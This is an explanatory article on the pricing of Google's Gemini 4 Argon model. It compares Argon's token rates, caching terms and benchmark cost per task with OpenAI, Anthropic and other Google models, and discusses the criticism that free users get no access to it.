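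Argon costs the same per token at any prompt length, according to Morph and Puter. Google Cloud's price list has a general rule that prompts over 200,000 tokens are charged at higher "long context" rates, but it lists no such rate for Argon, though it lists one for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This makes Argon's costs easier to predict. If a prompt grows from 190,000 to 210,000 tokens, the input costs 8 cents more at the full rate. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same change would raise the price of every token in the request, which gives developers a reason to keep prompts below the threshold.

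A long prompt is still expensive if the software sends it often. A million tokens of new input cost $4 at the full rate, so ten questions about the same million tokens would cost $40 in input without caching. If Google read the material from the cache for all but the first question, the input would cost about $5.80.

The tokens in a single request can cost at most about $21 on the standard tier. That would happen if a developer sent a very short prompt and Argon filled the rest of the context window with output, including its reasoning. Few requests will come close to that, but an agent can make hundreds a day, and the context window doesn't limit their combined cost.

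## How does Argon's price compare with GPT-6.1 Sol and other models?

From 13 October to 30 November 2026, Argon had the same basic token prices as GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-priced OpenAI model. Since 1 December it has cost twice as much as Sol for most work. It now costs the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and half as much as GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest top model.

Two models with the same token prices can cost different amounts for the same job, because one may use far more tokens and each company splits text into tokens in its own way.

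### GPT-6.1 Sol's place in OpenAI's range

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, the day before Google unveiled Argon (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*). Sol was the middle of three models, between GPT-6 Astra, the most capable, and GPT-6 Luna, a fast, very cheap model for simple work in bulk. In *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, OpenAI promised nearly Astra's intelligence at a fifth of Astra's input and output prices.

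An outside test supports that description. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares models from many companies, scored GPT-6.1 Sol at 52 on its Intelligence Index and both Argon and GPT-6 Astra at 53. Sol was therefore close to Argon in both measured ability and price, though Google sold Argon as its flagship and OpenAI sold Sol as an everyday model.

Sol's rates of $2 for input and $10 for output were already public when Google announced Argon. OpenAI had introduced them on 22 September with the previous version, GPT-6 Sol, which cost at most half as much as its predecessor. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited the cut to better caching and more efficient inference (running a finished model to answer requests). A week later, OpenAI kept those rates for GPT-6.1 Sol and cut the price of cached input from $0.20 to $0.10.

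In late October, OpenAI added GPT-6.1 Terra for visual reasoning and computer-based work. Its input, cached-input and output rates were half Sol's, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets GPT-6.1 Terra API Input Price at $1 Per Million Tokens* (2026).

### Where the prices matched

The Sol prices below come from OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, as of 12 October, the day before Argon went on public sale. All prices are in US dollars per million tokens.

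| Charge | GPT-6.1 Sol | Argon, introductory | Argon, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $2.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Cached input | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Output | $10.00 | $10.00 | $20.00 |
| Batch or flex, input / output | $1.00 / $5.00 | $1.00 / $5.00 | $2.00 / $10.00 |
| Priority or "fast", input / output | $4.00 / $20.00 | $3.60 / $18.00 | $7.20 / $36.00 |
| Input stored in the cache | $2.50 | No extra charge | No extra charge |
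| Long prompt, input / output | $4.00 / $15.00 | $2.00 / $10.00 | $4.00 / $20.00 |

These two price lists are the evidence that the models' prices match. Artificial Analysis also compared the two models on 30 September, but it measured the cost of finished tasks, which differed widely.

Argon's introductory rate matched GPT-6.1 Sol's price for new input, cached input and output on the standard tier, and on the half-price batch and flex tiers. Both companies also charged 10% more when customers chose the region where their data would be processed. The prices differed in four ways.

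OpenAI charged twice its standard rate for faster replies, while Google charged 1.8 times its own. OpenAI also had an "ultrafast" tier at six times its standard rate.

OpenAI charged 1.25 times the new-input rate for text it cached for reuse, while Google charged nothing extra for caching with Argon. The 16-request coding job described earlier cost $1.18 on Argon at the introductory rate. The same tokens would have cost $1.28 on Sol if OpenAI had cached all the new input.

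OpenAI charged more per token for long prompts, but Google did not for Argon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page for developers, puts the threshold for that model at 272,000 input tokens. Above it, the input and cache rates double and the output rate rises by half for the entire request. If Sol had the same threshold, a request with 500,000 tokens of documents and a 10,000-token answer would have cost $2.15 on Sol, before any charge for storing the text, and $1.10 on Argon.

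**Search.** OpenAI charged $10 per 1,000 web searches, while Google charged $14 after the free monthly allowance. OpenAI also charged for the text that a search returned, and Google did not. At Sol's input rate, the $4 difference pays for about 2,000 tokens of returned text per search. If both companies count searches in the same way, Sol's searches cost more than Argon's when they returned more text than that.

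### How long the match lasted

Argon cost the general public the same as GPT-6.1 Sol for 49 days, but Argon's price was temporary. In its October price list, OpenAI labeled the older GPT-5.6 Sol's pricing as promotional, but not GPT-6.1 Sol's. Developers comparing the two companies' lists that month could see that Argon would become the more expensive model unless OpenAI also raised its price.

OpenAI kept the price of GPT-6.1 Sol when it released GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. On 21 November, it listed both models at $2 for new input, $0.10 for cached input and $10 for output. The newer model may still cost less to use, because OpenAI promised in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it would get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

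OpenAI did change some of the terms around those rates:

- Developers could pay $5 per million tokens to keep text in the cache for 12 hours, or $2.50 for 30 minutes.
- OpenAI began winding down flex and left it out of GPT-6.2 Sol. Developers could instead get 30% off if they accepted a reply within two hours, or 40% off within eight hours. Batch stayed at half price.
- Ultrafast service cost three times the standard rate on GPT-6.2 Sol, with a rise to six times planned for March 2027.

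Argon users can't buy guaranteed storage like this, so a team that returns to the same documents every few hours can plan its caching costs more easily with OpenAI.

### Argon against Sol since December

On 1 December, Argon became twice as expensive as Sol for new input, cached input and output on the standard tier, assuming OpenAI kept its late-November prices. Argon's discounted batch and flex prices only match Sol's standard prices.

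The gap is slightly smaller for work that relies on caching, because OpenAI charges for storing text. The 16-request job now costs $2.36 on Argon, about 1.8 times the $1.28 it would cost on Sol.

Long prompts are an exception. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Sol*, a software directory listing, shows that OpenAI kept the surcharge on prompts above 272,000 input tokens for its new model. Above that length, new input costs $4 on both models, while output costs $20 on Argon and $15 on Sol.

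Storage charges can make Sol more expensive than Argon. If OpenAI stores a long prompt for 30 minutes, Sol's input costs $5 per million tokens, $1 more than Argon's. Argon's output costs $5 more per million than Sol's. When the prompt is stored, Argon is therefore cheaper if a request has more than five times as much new input as output, which is common when a model reads a large archive and writes a short report. The 500,000-token request above costs $2.20 on Argon, compared with $2.15 on Sol without storage and $2.65 with it.

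GPT-6.2 Sol also has a lower output limit, which TrustList gives as 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of Argon's maximum. A developer who needs a longer document would have to split the work into several requests.

### OpenAI's top models and Claude

The table compares Argon's full rate with the prices of rival models. OpenAI's prices come from its 21 November list, except for Luna's and Terra's standard rates, which come from the October list and EconoTimes.

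| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | – | $20.00 |
| **Gemini 4 Argon, full rate** | **$4.00** | **$0.20** | **$20.00** |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $0.05 | $5.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

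When Argon went on sale, it cost a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra for new input and output, and a tenth as much for cached input, although the two models had the same score from Artificial Analysis.

In October, OpenAI's top model cost five times as much as Argon per input or output token, but by December its successor cost only twice as much. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November at $8 and $40, a fifth less than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also cut the price of cached input by 60%. Two weeks later, Google doubled Argon's rates.

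Argon's full rate matches that of Claude Opus 5.5, which Faisal listed at $4 for input and $20 for output on 1 December. Those prices come from a news report, not Anthropic's price list. They also leave out cached input, which can make up most of the tokens in an agent's work, so the two models may not cost the same for agent work.

Anthropic also sells a cheaper line of models called Sonnet. Franzen's September article described GPT-6 Sol's prices of $2 and $10 as "Sonnet-class". By that rough comparison, Argon launched at about Sonnet's price and rose to Opus's price on 1 December.

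### Argon in Google's own range

Google Cloud listed these standard-tier prices at the end of November. The last column shows what the same 16-request coding job would cost at those prices, assuming every model uses the same number of tokens and reads all the repeated input from the cache.

| Google model | New input | Cached input | Output | Coding job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon and Carbon, through 30 November | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $1.18 |
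| Argon and Carbon, from 1 December | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $2.36 |
| Neon | $3.00 | $0.15 | $15.00 | $1.77 |
| Hydrogen | $1.50 | $0.075 | $7.50 | $0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, up to 200,000 input tokens | $2.00 | $0.20 | $12.00 | $1.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, longer prompts | $4.00 | $0.40 | $18.00 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, through 31 December | $0.75 | $0.075 | $3.75 | $0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 1 January 2027 | $1.50 | $0.15 | $7.50 | $1.02 |

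Carbon went on sale four weeks after Argon, so its customers had only three weeks at the lower price. Faisal described Carbon as a version of Argon that Google had tuned for longer reasoning. If Carbon generates more reasoning tokens than Argon for the same job, it will cost more despite the identical rates.

When Google introduced Neon on 18 November, Argon cost a third less per token. Argon's price doubled on 1 December while Neon's stayed the same, making Argon a third more expensive.

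Neon's tokens therefore weren't cheaper than Argon's until December, although Kavukcuoglu advertised Neon's "lower cost". Google may have been comparing Neon with Argon's full rate or with other companies' models, or meant that Neon needed fewer tokens.

Neon's price advantage over Argon will shrink for some customers on 12 January 2027, when Google starts charging $3.75 per million tokens for input that it stores in Neon's cache. If Google stored all the new input in the coding job, the job would cost $1.92 on Neon instead of $1.77, which is still 19% less than on Argon.

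The comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also depends on the date. At the introductory rate, Argon cost the same as the older model for new input in short prompts and less for everything else. Customers could switch from the older model, which Artificial Analysis had scored at only 30, to a much more capable one without paying more per token. At the full rate, Argon costs twice as much for new input in short prompts. For prompts over 200,000 tokens, new input costs the same on both models, cached input costs half as much on Argon, and output costs $2 more per million tokens on Argon.

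Gemini 3.8 Flash is the cheaper alternative to Argon. Uncached input on Argon cost about 2.7 times as much as on Flash in November and costs about 5.3 times as much in December. Google plans to double Flash's price on 1 January, which will bring the ratio back to about 2.7. The difference is smaller for cached input, because Google discounts it by 95% on Argon and 90% on Flash. In November, cached input cost 10 cents on Argon and 7.5 cents on Flash.

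### Why Google may have chosen these prices

Google calls the launch prices of $2 and $10 "introductory" and "promotional", but you can't tell from those labels why it chose them or why it set the later prices at double. Any fuller explanation is an inference from the prices and their timing.

Google may have wanted to match OpenAI's prices, since GPT-6 Sol's prices of $2 and $10 had been public for eight days when Google announced Argon. The discounts on cached input are stronger evidence. OpenAI raised its discount on Sol from 90% to 95% on 29 September, and a day later Artificial Analysis reported that Google had raised its own to 95%. Google could have made that change overnight in response, but it may already have planned it.

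Argon's headline rates of $2 and $10 also have a simpler explanation that doesn't depend on OpenAI's prices. They are half of Argon's full rates of $4 and $20, and Google was offering the same discount on Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash.

A low opening price could also have helped Google win back developers after its long wait for a flagship. Once a team has written and tested its software with one model, switching takes work, and some teams will pay more to avoid it. But GPT-6.1 Sol remained on sale at the old price, which was a risk for Google.

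OpenAI attributed its own low price to its models becoming cheaper to run. Lower running costs could also have helped Google afford Argon's promotional price, but they wouldn't explain why the price doubled after seven weeks.

The full rates make sense as a range, with input at $1.50 for Hydrogen, $3 for Neon, and $4 for Argon and Carbon. Neon had no introductory discount, so Google probably set its price with Argon's December rate in mind. If so, Neon cost more than Argon in November only because Argon was still discounted.

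## How much does a finished task cost?

In tests that Artificial Analysis published on 30 September 2026, Argon cost $1.99 per task at the introductory rate. GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26, and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72, even though its token prices matched Argon's. At the full rate, Argon would cost $3.98 per task, more than Astra, although Argon's tokens cost less than half as much.

The cost of a task depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as the price per token. One model may answer after brief reasoning, while another tries three approaches, checks each one and rereads the files. Artificial Analysis found that Solar Mini 4, a small model from the Korean company Upstage, cost about five times as much per task as GPT-6 Luna at similar token prices. Lower token use can also offset part of a higher price. GPT-6 Astra launched at 2.5 times the token prices of GPT-5.6 Sol but cost only about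 1.6 times as much per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

### How Artificial Analysis calculates the figure

The Intelligence Index combines tests of office work, coding, science and factual knowledge, and it had ten tests in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) began reporting the average cost per task and cached input in June.

For each test, the company adds up what the model's tokens cost at the provider's prices, including any charge for storing text in the cache, and divides by the number of tasks. It then averages the results, using each test's weight in the index:

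cost per task = sum of (*w* × *C* ÷ *N*) over all the tests

Here *C* is the cost of running a test, *N* is the number of tasks in it and *w* is its weight.

The weights greatly affect the average cost. In the current index, Artificial Analysis gives a 15% weight each to a set of 91 office projects and a set of 3,000 factual questions, so a dollar spent on one project raises the average as much as a dollar spent on each of 33 questions. The projects are also far longer, since a model can take up to 500 turns on each.

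Artificial Analysis takes token counts from the provider, but it calculates the cached share of input from the model's typical share in live measurements, rather than the share recorded during the test. This stops a run with an unusually high or low cached share from distorting the cost, but a developer whose requests are far apart may get a much smaller discount than the calculation assumes. It's unclear how much live data there was for Argon on 30 September, two weeks before its public release.

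### Failed tasks cost money too

The average includes tasks the model got wrong. A developer who needs a correct result may have to pay for several attempts. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026), an analyst note from before Argon's release, estimates the cost per correct result by dividing the cost of an attempt by the chance of success. A $1.20 attempt works out at $1.33 per success if the model succeeds 90% of the time, and $1.85 if it succeeds 65% of the time.

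On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Argon succeeded 57% of the time and Astra 59%. By PitchBook's method, both would need about 1.7 attempts per success, so retries barely change the comparison. The method underestimates the attempts both models need, because a model that fails a task once is more likely than average to fail it again.

A mistake can cost more than the tokens. Elsewhere in its note, PitchBook adds $17 for failure, about nine times the highest token bill in its table. This could favour Argon, which is less likely to guess when it doesn't know a fact. The factual test implies roughly these results per 100 questions:

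| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 50 | 7 or 8 | 42 or 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 |

Astra answered more questions correctly, but it gave more than twice as many wrong answers as Argon. Argon could be cheaper for a company that would act on a wrong answer without checking it, even with a higher token bill.

### Argon against GPT-6 Astra

The totals and token counts below come from the September version of the index. The columns for output and for everything else are calculated from those figures and the models' prices.

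| Model and effort setting | Score | Output tokens per task | Output cost | Everything else | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon, high, introductory rate | 53 | 62,000 | $0.62 | $1.37 | $1.99 |
| Argon, high, full rate | 53 | 62,000 | $1.24 | $2.74 | $3.98 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 53 | 27,000 | $1.35 | $1.91 | $3.26 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 51 | 12,000 | $0.60 | $1.13 | $1.73 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 52 | – | – | – | $0.72 |

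At the introductory rate, Argon matched Astra's top score for about 60% of the cost. At the full rate it costs about 22% more.

Artificial Analysis based that comparison on each model's highest setting, which is "high" for Argon and "max" for Astra. Each company names its own settings, and the names don't correspond to a common scale. Comparing top settings is a reasonable way to judge which model is more capable, but it is less useful for comparing cost, because the last few points can be very expensive. Between high and max, Astra's cost per task rises by 88% and its score rises by two points.

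The figures for Astra at high effort come from Memeburn's *Gemini 4 Argon vs GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an analysis of Artificial Analysis' data. At that setting, Astra was 13% cheaper than Argon at the introductory rate and is 57% cheaper at the full rate. For a developer who could accept a score of 51, Astra was the cheaper choice even before December.

### Output is less than a third of Argon's bill

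Argon's bill was 26 cents higher than Astra's at high effort, and nearly all of the difference came from costs other than output. Memeburn attributes the difference to Argon's output, which was about five times as long as Astra's. But Astra's output tokens cost five times as much as Argon's at the introductory rate, so the two models' output cost almost the same, at 62 and 60 cents.

At the full rate, Argon's output still costs less than Astra's at max effort, $1.24 compared with $1.35. Argon costs more overall because everything other than output costs $2.74, compared with $1.91 for Astra.

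Most of the rest is probably input. At the introductory rate, $1.37 would buy 685,000 tokens of new input, 13.7 million tokens of cached input, or about 4.7 million tokens if 90% came from the cache. Those are plausible quantities for an agent that resends its whole history at every step. Some of the other tests also start with a lot of text. One has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents, and the model receives the complete text and usually page images.

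Argon must have used much more input than Astra, or had a smaller share of it cached. If the cached share was the same for both models, Argon used at least 3.6 times as much input as Astra did at max effort. It may have taken more steps. Long output can also add to the input bill, because an agent's earlier answers become part of its later requests. Artificial Analysis also ran Argon with a feature that pauses a very long response and resumes it in a follow-up call, which may have added some input.

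The calculation is sound for the average task, because Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* applies the same weights to output tokens as to cost. The calculation doesn't describe any particular task, since output may be most of the bill for a short factual question and a small part for a long office project.

In the unweighted totals for running the whole index, however, Argon was cheaper than Astra at high effort, at $2,407 against $2,925. Argon's 113 million output tokens made up 47% of its total. Astra's cost advantage in the average therefore seems to come from the long tasks, which count for more there, while Argon seems to be cheaper on the numerous short questions.

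Asking an Argon agent for shorter answers would directly affect less than a third of the average bill. Cutting unnecessary steps and reading more input from the cache could save more.

### The same prices as Sol, but a larger bill

Comparing Argon with GPT-6.1 Sol shows most clearly how much token use matters, because the two had the same basic prices until December. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) put Sol's average cost at $0.72 per task at max effort. Argon cost $1.99 per task, about 2.8 times as much, and scored one point higher. At the full rate, Argon costs $3.98 per task.

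Longer output can't explain all of the cost gap between Argon and Sol, because Argon's costs excluding output were $1.37, nearly twice Sol's total. OpenAI also charges for storing text in the cache, which should have narrowed the gap.

GPT-6.1 Sol cost 31% less per task than GPT-6 Sol, down from $1.05 to $0.72, even though it generated 10–30% more output and the prices of new input and output were the same. OpenAI had halved the price of cached input. Either cached input had made up most of the cost of a task on GPT-6 Sol, or GPT-6.1 Sol also needed less input.

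### Carbon and Neon in the October index

Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index on 27 October. It added tests of scientific research and of writing code changes that a real project would accept, and it removed or replaced several older tests. Costs from the two versions aren't comparable. At the same full rate, Argon's cost per task rose from $3.98 to $7.68 because the tasks had changed.

| Model and effort setting | Score | Cost per task, without discounts |
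|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $10.04 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 59 | $7.76 |
| **Gemini 4 Argon, high** | **50** | **$7.68** |
| Gemini 4 Neon, xhigh | 61 | $6.44 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.25 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, high | 60 | Under $3.88 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | About $0.94 |

The scores for Neon and GPT-6.2 Sol date from mid-November, when Carbon's had risen to 60.

Argon cost about 23% more than Astra at the full rate, almost the same difference as in September. But Argon now scored seven points lower, so their earlier tie depended on which tests were in the index.

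Carbon has the same token prices as Argon and cost 8 cents (1%) more per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Carbon also scored nine points higher. These results give developers who can use either model little reason to choose Argon. One exception is work where wrong answers cause serious problems, because Argon still guessed less often than any other model tested.

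Neon offers a larger saving. Its tokens are a quarter cheaper than Carbon's, so at its highest setting, xhigh, it cost 17% less despite generating about 15% more output. It also averaged about 21 minutes per task, compared with 36 for Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported that Neon matched Carbon's score at one setting lower, for less than half of Carbon's full cost.

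That result may explain Google's claim of a "lower cost" for Neon. Compared with Carbon at its discounted price, Neon cost 66% more per task at xhigh but slightly less at high.

OpenAI's prices per task were lower still. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score for about 15% of Astra's cost, which comes to roughly 94 cents per task. Argon at the full rate costs about eight times as much per task as Sol, has twice the token prices and scores lower. On 17 November, the day before Neon came out, only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and none from Google, offered the best score available at their cost per task.

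### Other kinds of work

The research company SemiAnalysis measured costs independently with its own benchmark, GDPx. Carbon came a close second to Claude Opus 5.5 and cost a little over $16 per task, according to the Japanese technology site HelenTech's *Gemini 4 Carbon、GDPx ベンチマークで 2 位*. That is about twice the cost Artificial Analysis measured for Carbon at the full rate. The result can't confirm Argon's cost, but it suggests that any benchmark's dollar figure is a poor basis for a budget. The ratios between models are more useful, though they also depend on the task.

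Argon compares best on cost when a developer sends one very long document and needs one answer. The document determines the amount of input, so a more efficient model can't save much by taking fewer steps. Memeburn priced a request with 500,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, without caching. It would cost about $11.50 on GPT-6 Astra, including OpenAI's surcharge for long prompts, and $2.40 on Argon at the full rate. If Argon generated four times as much output, the request would still cost $3.60. On Artificial Analysis' long-document test, Argon was 80% accurate and Astra at max effort was 81% accurate.

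## Does the lack of free access limit Argon's appeal?

The lack of free access probably limits Argon's appeal among casual users of the Gemini app, who must subscribe to find out whether it is better for them. Developers have less reason to complain, since they can test it for a few dollars. The effect on Google's business is still unknown because the latest quarter reported by Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended on 30 September 2026, two weeks before Argon went on public sale.

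### Where the criticism came from

Quintet (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon Rolls Out in Canada*, and Ars Technica both warned readers in their 13 October headlines that they would have to pay for Argon. Le Fil IA's *Gemini 4 Argon arrive dans l'app Gemini et Antigravity* (2026), an AI-written French summary of the Ars Technica article, adds that even subscribers to entry-level plans didn't get full access.

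TechRadar's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is incredibly smart*, published on 27 October, addressed mainstream appeal more directly than a headline about a paywall does. In it, Eric Hal Schwartz asked why the average Gemini user would need so powerful a model, and called it "a little much for helping write an email".

But Schwartz was questioning Argon's usefulness, and if most people have no use for Argon, free access would do little for its popularity. The complaint about free access assumes that ordinary users would want Argon once they had tried it. No prominent critic seems to have made that full argument in October, so the criticism rests on a restriction that a couple of outlets stressed and a third outlet's separate doubt about Argon's usefulness.

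Google made itself easier to criticize by putting "available for everyone" in the page title of Kavukcuoglu's October announcement, since search engines often show page titles in their results. "Everyone" makes some sense compared with the previous two weeks, when people outside the Fairwind Program couldn't get Argon at any price. But a person with a free app account who clicked on that title still couldn't have tried Argon.

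### People who use the app

The complaint is most convincing when applied to Google's promises about everyday use, which included better writing. Oberoi wrote that Google was bringing Argon to "everyday users" and that it was better at regular tasks as well as coding. A company choosing a coding model can look at test results, but no test score can show whether someone will like how Argon writes. People have to use it for a while to find out, and most had to pay $19.99 first.

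However, Google mostly aimed Argon at professionals. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), described the October launch as a release to developers and businesses. According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon*, Google advertised the model's first place on the Vals Index, which tests models on finance, coding, legal and tax work. Even in its post for app users, *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026), Google led with "frontier reasoning and agentic coding". A model can sell well to law firms and software teams without becoming popular with casual users.

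Some people could also use Argon in the app without paying for a subscription. *Google AI Pro trials are misleading, and subscribers are finding out* (Keverenge, 2026) describes how Google gives some customers AI Pro as a free trial. Buyers of eligible Pixel 11 Pro phones get six months, which Google values at almost $120, and buyers of its Googlebook laptops get 12 months. Google has also offered students a free year. AI Pro included Argon in the Gemini app and AI Mode, and the restrictions Keverenge found on trial accounts didn't apply to either product.

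Some people had free access, including students, who are one of the most mainstream audiences for chatbots. But phone buyers who got it had already spent a lot of money with Google, and someone who only wants to compare Argon with ChatGPT for an afternoon won't buy a laptop to get access.

### Trial subscribers and Antigravity

Those free trials caused the angriest complaints of the launch. When Google added Argon to Antigravity for AI Pro subscribers in mid-October, it gave paying subscribers a weekly Argon allowance on top of their existing Gemini 3.8 Flash allowance. Subscribers on free trials got no Argon in Antigravity.

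One Pixel 10 Pro XL owner, who had spent over €1,000 on a phone that came with a year of AI Pro, wrote on X, "If the bundled year doesn't count as Pro, say so on the box." Other buyers said on Reddit that the included subscription had influenced their decision to upgrade. Keverenge found that Google's terms for the Pixel 11 Pro and Googlebook offers state when billing begins but don't list the features that trial subscribers miss.

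The size of the payment didn't seem to matter. Students on a discounted plan reported that they could use Argon in Antigravity, while students on a free year couldn't.

Computing costs may explain part of this, because coding agents use many tokens. Google also withheld two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, from trial users of Antigravity, so Argon wasn't a special case. But trial subscribers also don't get YouTube Premium Lite or a 10% credit at the Google Store, neither of which involves running a large model. Google seems to give trial users less in general, perhaps to encourage them to pay.

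Some of them wanted to pay but had trouble finding out how. Google pointed them to an online form for switching from a trial to a paid plan and said it was working on an easier process. This is slight evidence that withholding Argon can lead people to pay as well as annoy them. But it comes from a handful of posts by people who already used a coding tool, so it is weak evidence about the average Gemini user.

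### Developers who want to test it

Google's defence is simpler here, because it was already charging developers for its best models well before Argon. In its mid-August API price list, Google listed access to its "most advanced models" as a benefit of the paid tier. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had no free API tier, although Gemini 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Flash did, as did the later Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Argon's terms are consistent with Google's earlier ones, but they can still put people off. The low cost of a test matters more. Sending Argon 100 prompts of 1,000 tokens each and getting replies of 2,000 tokens each, including reasoning, cost $2.20 at the introductory rate and costs $4.40 now. Anyone seriously considering Argon for a commercial product can afford that.

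Beginners may worry less about the price than about handing over a payment card without knowing how large the bill could become. *Gemini API Free Tier's Role*, a post on Google's developer forum from after the release of Gemini 3, describes a year spent recommending the free tier to people without a budget, mostly students and new programmers. According to the post, "Logan", presumably Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Google's developer products, worried that new developers might release an app and receive a very large bill.

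A free tier removes that risk. Prepayment, which the August price list describes as the first stage of paid use, should at least limit a developer's loss to the amount they prepaid. It doesn't help a student who has no card.

Losing such students might hurt Google later if they learn on another company's model and then recommend it at work. The free Flash models reduce that risk. A student can build a prototype on Flash and, once they have money, often switch to Argon by changing the model's name in the code and testing again. But they can't tell from using Flash whether Argon could solve a problem that Flash can't, which is the main thing they would want to know before paying.

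Developers had also become used to free access. Google once offered Gemini 2.5 Pro on the free API tier, and by December 2025 people on the forum were complaining that they could no longer use it. In another thread, *Do they really think we wouldn't notice a 92% free tier quota*, users complained about a steep cut in free use. One predicted that most free users would never buy Gemini 3 and would look elsewhere.

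The first half of that prediction supports Google's decision, since there is little point in spending money to win over people who will never pay, while the second half supports the critics. The whole prediction is one person's guess about an older model, in a thread with about 25 replies. Another user pointed out that free users give Google their data, so they have some value to the company even if they never pay.

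### What free access might cost Google

Argon's long reasoning makes it expensive to offer for free. At the $1.99 per task that Artificial Analysis measured in September, AI Pro's monthly fee of $19.99 would buy ten tasks through the API, or five at the full rate.

Those prices include any profit Google makes. Google hasn't said what it spends on a task, but its discounts offer a rough clue. In November a developer could run Argon in batches for a quarter of today's standard price, which would bring a $3.98 task down to about $1. If Google wasn't selling at a loss, each of those tasks cost it less than that, and AI Pro's fee would cover at least 20 of them. But Google may well have accepted a loss to attract customers.

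Most questions to a chatbot are also much smaller than the tasks in Artificial Analysis's tests. A 500-token question that leads to 3,000 tokens of reasoning and answer costs 6.2 cents at the API's list price. If 100 million people each asked one such question a day, the total would be $6.2 million a day, or about $2.3 billion a year. At a quarter of list price, it would still be more than $560 million.

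This is a good reason for Google to limit free access, but it doesn't fully explain why free users got no access to Argon at all. Ludditus' *Some changes in Gemini AI* (2026) reproduces a notice describing usage limits based on computing. Under those limits, Google could have offered Argon to free accounts and let one or two questions use up the allowance. Free users could then have tried the model, and Google's costs would have stayed about the same.

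Google may have worried about demand in the first weeks, when millions of people would have tried Argon at once. It may also have wanted to keep Argon as a reason to subscribe. The second explanation fits better with the exclusion of AI Plus subscribers, who were already paying and had a larger allowance.

### How Google and its rivals had treated free users

Google had given free accounts at least some use of its earlier flagships in the app.

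| Model | Free app account | AI Pro | AI Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 prompts a day | 100 prompts a day | 500 prompts a day |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, April 2026 | "Basic access", no promised number | 100 prompts a day | 500 prompts a day |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | None | Included, with an allowance based on computing effort | Included, with a larger allowance |

The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from Briefly's *Google puts Gemini largely behind paywall*, a repost of an article from the technology site Techzine. Free users also had a context window of 32,000 tokens, compared with one million for subscribers, so they couldn't test the older model on a long document.

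Five prompts a day isn't much, and the headline shows that people were already complaining about a paywall then, but it was enough for free users to ask two chatbots the same question and compare the answers. Google removed that option with Argon. Free users who had been given at least limited access to each new flagship in the app had some reason to feel that the terms had got worse.

Google soon made another Gemini 4 model, Hydrogen, available to everyone in the Gemini app and on every API tier. Hydrogen's tokens cost less than half as much as Argon's, so it is cheaper to give away. People could then try a Gemini 4 model for free, but they still couldn't use Hydrogen to find out whether Argon was worth paying for.

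When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave free ChatGPT users a limited number of messages with the model, then moved them to a smaller one. That year, Anthropic offered free Claude users its mid-range Sonnet 4 but kept the more capable Opus 4 for subscribers. Google's terms for Argon were closer to Anthropic's.

Both rivals had replaced those models by October 2026 and may have changed their free plans too. For someone choosing a free chatbot, the useful comparison is between the companies' free models, so Argon's quality doesn't matter. Even with the best paid model, Google could lose that person to ChatGPT if its free Flash model isn't good enough.

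### What the usage figures could show

In October 2025, Alphabet reported more than 650 million monthly users of the Gemini app and over 300 million paid subscriptions across its services. Those figures are a year older than Argon, and the subscriptions are mostly for products such as YouTube and online storage. A family that pays for extra photo storage counts as a subscriber even if no one in it has opened Gemini.

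Google's results for October to December 2026 will be the first to include Argon, but they will be hard to interpret. Google released Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen in the same quarter, and people buy phones that come with free trials of AI Pro before Christmas. Free models could account for all of any growth in Gemini users. Argon may contribute to a rise in subscriptions, but so may the storage, video tools or YouTube benefits in the same plans.

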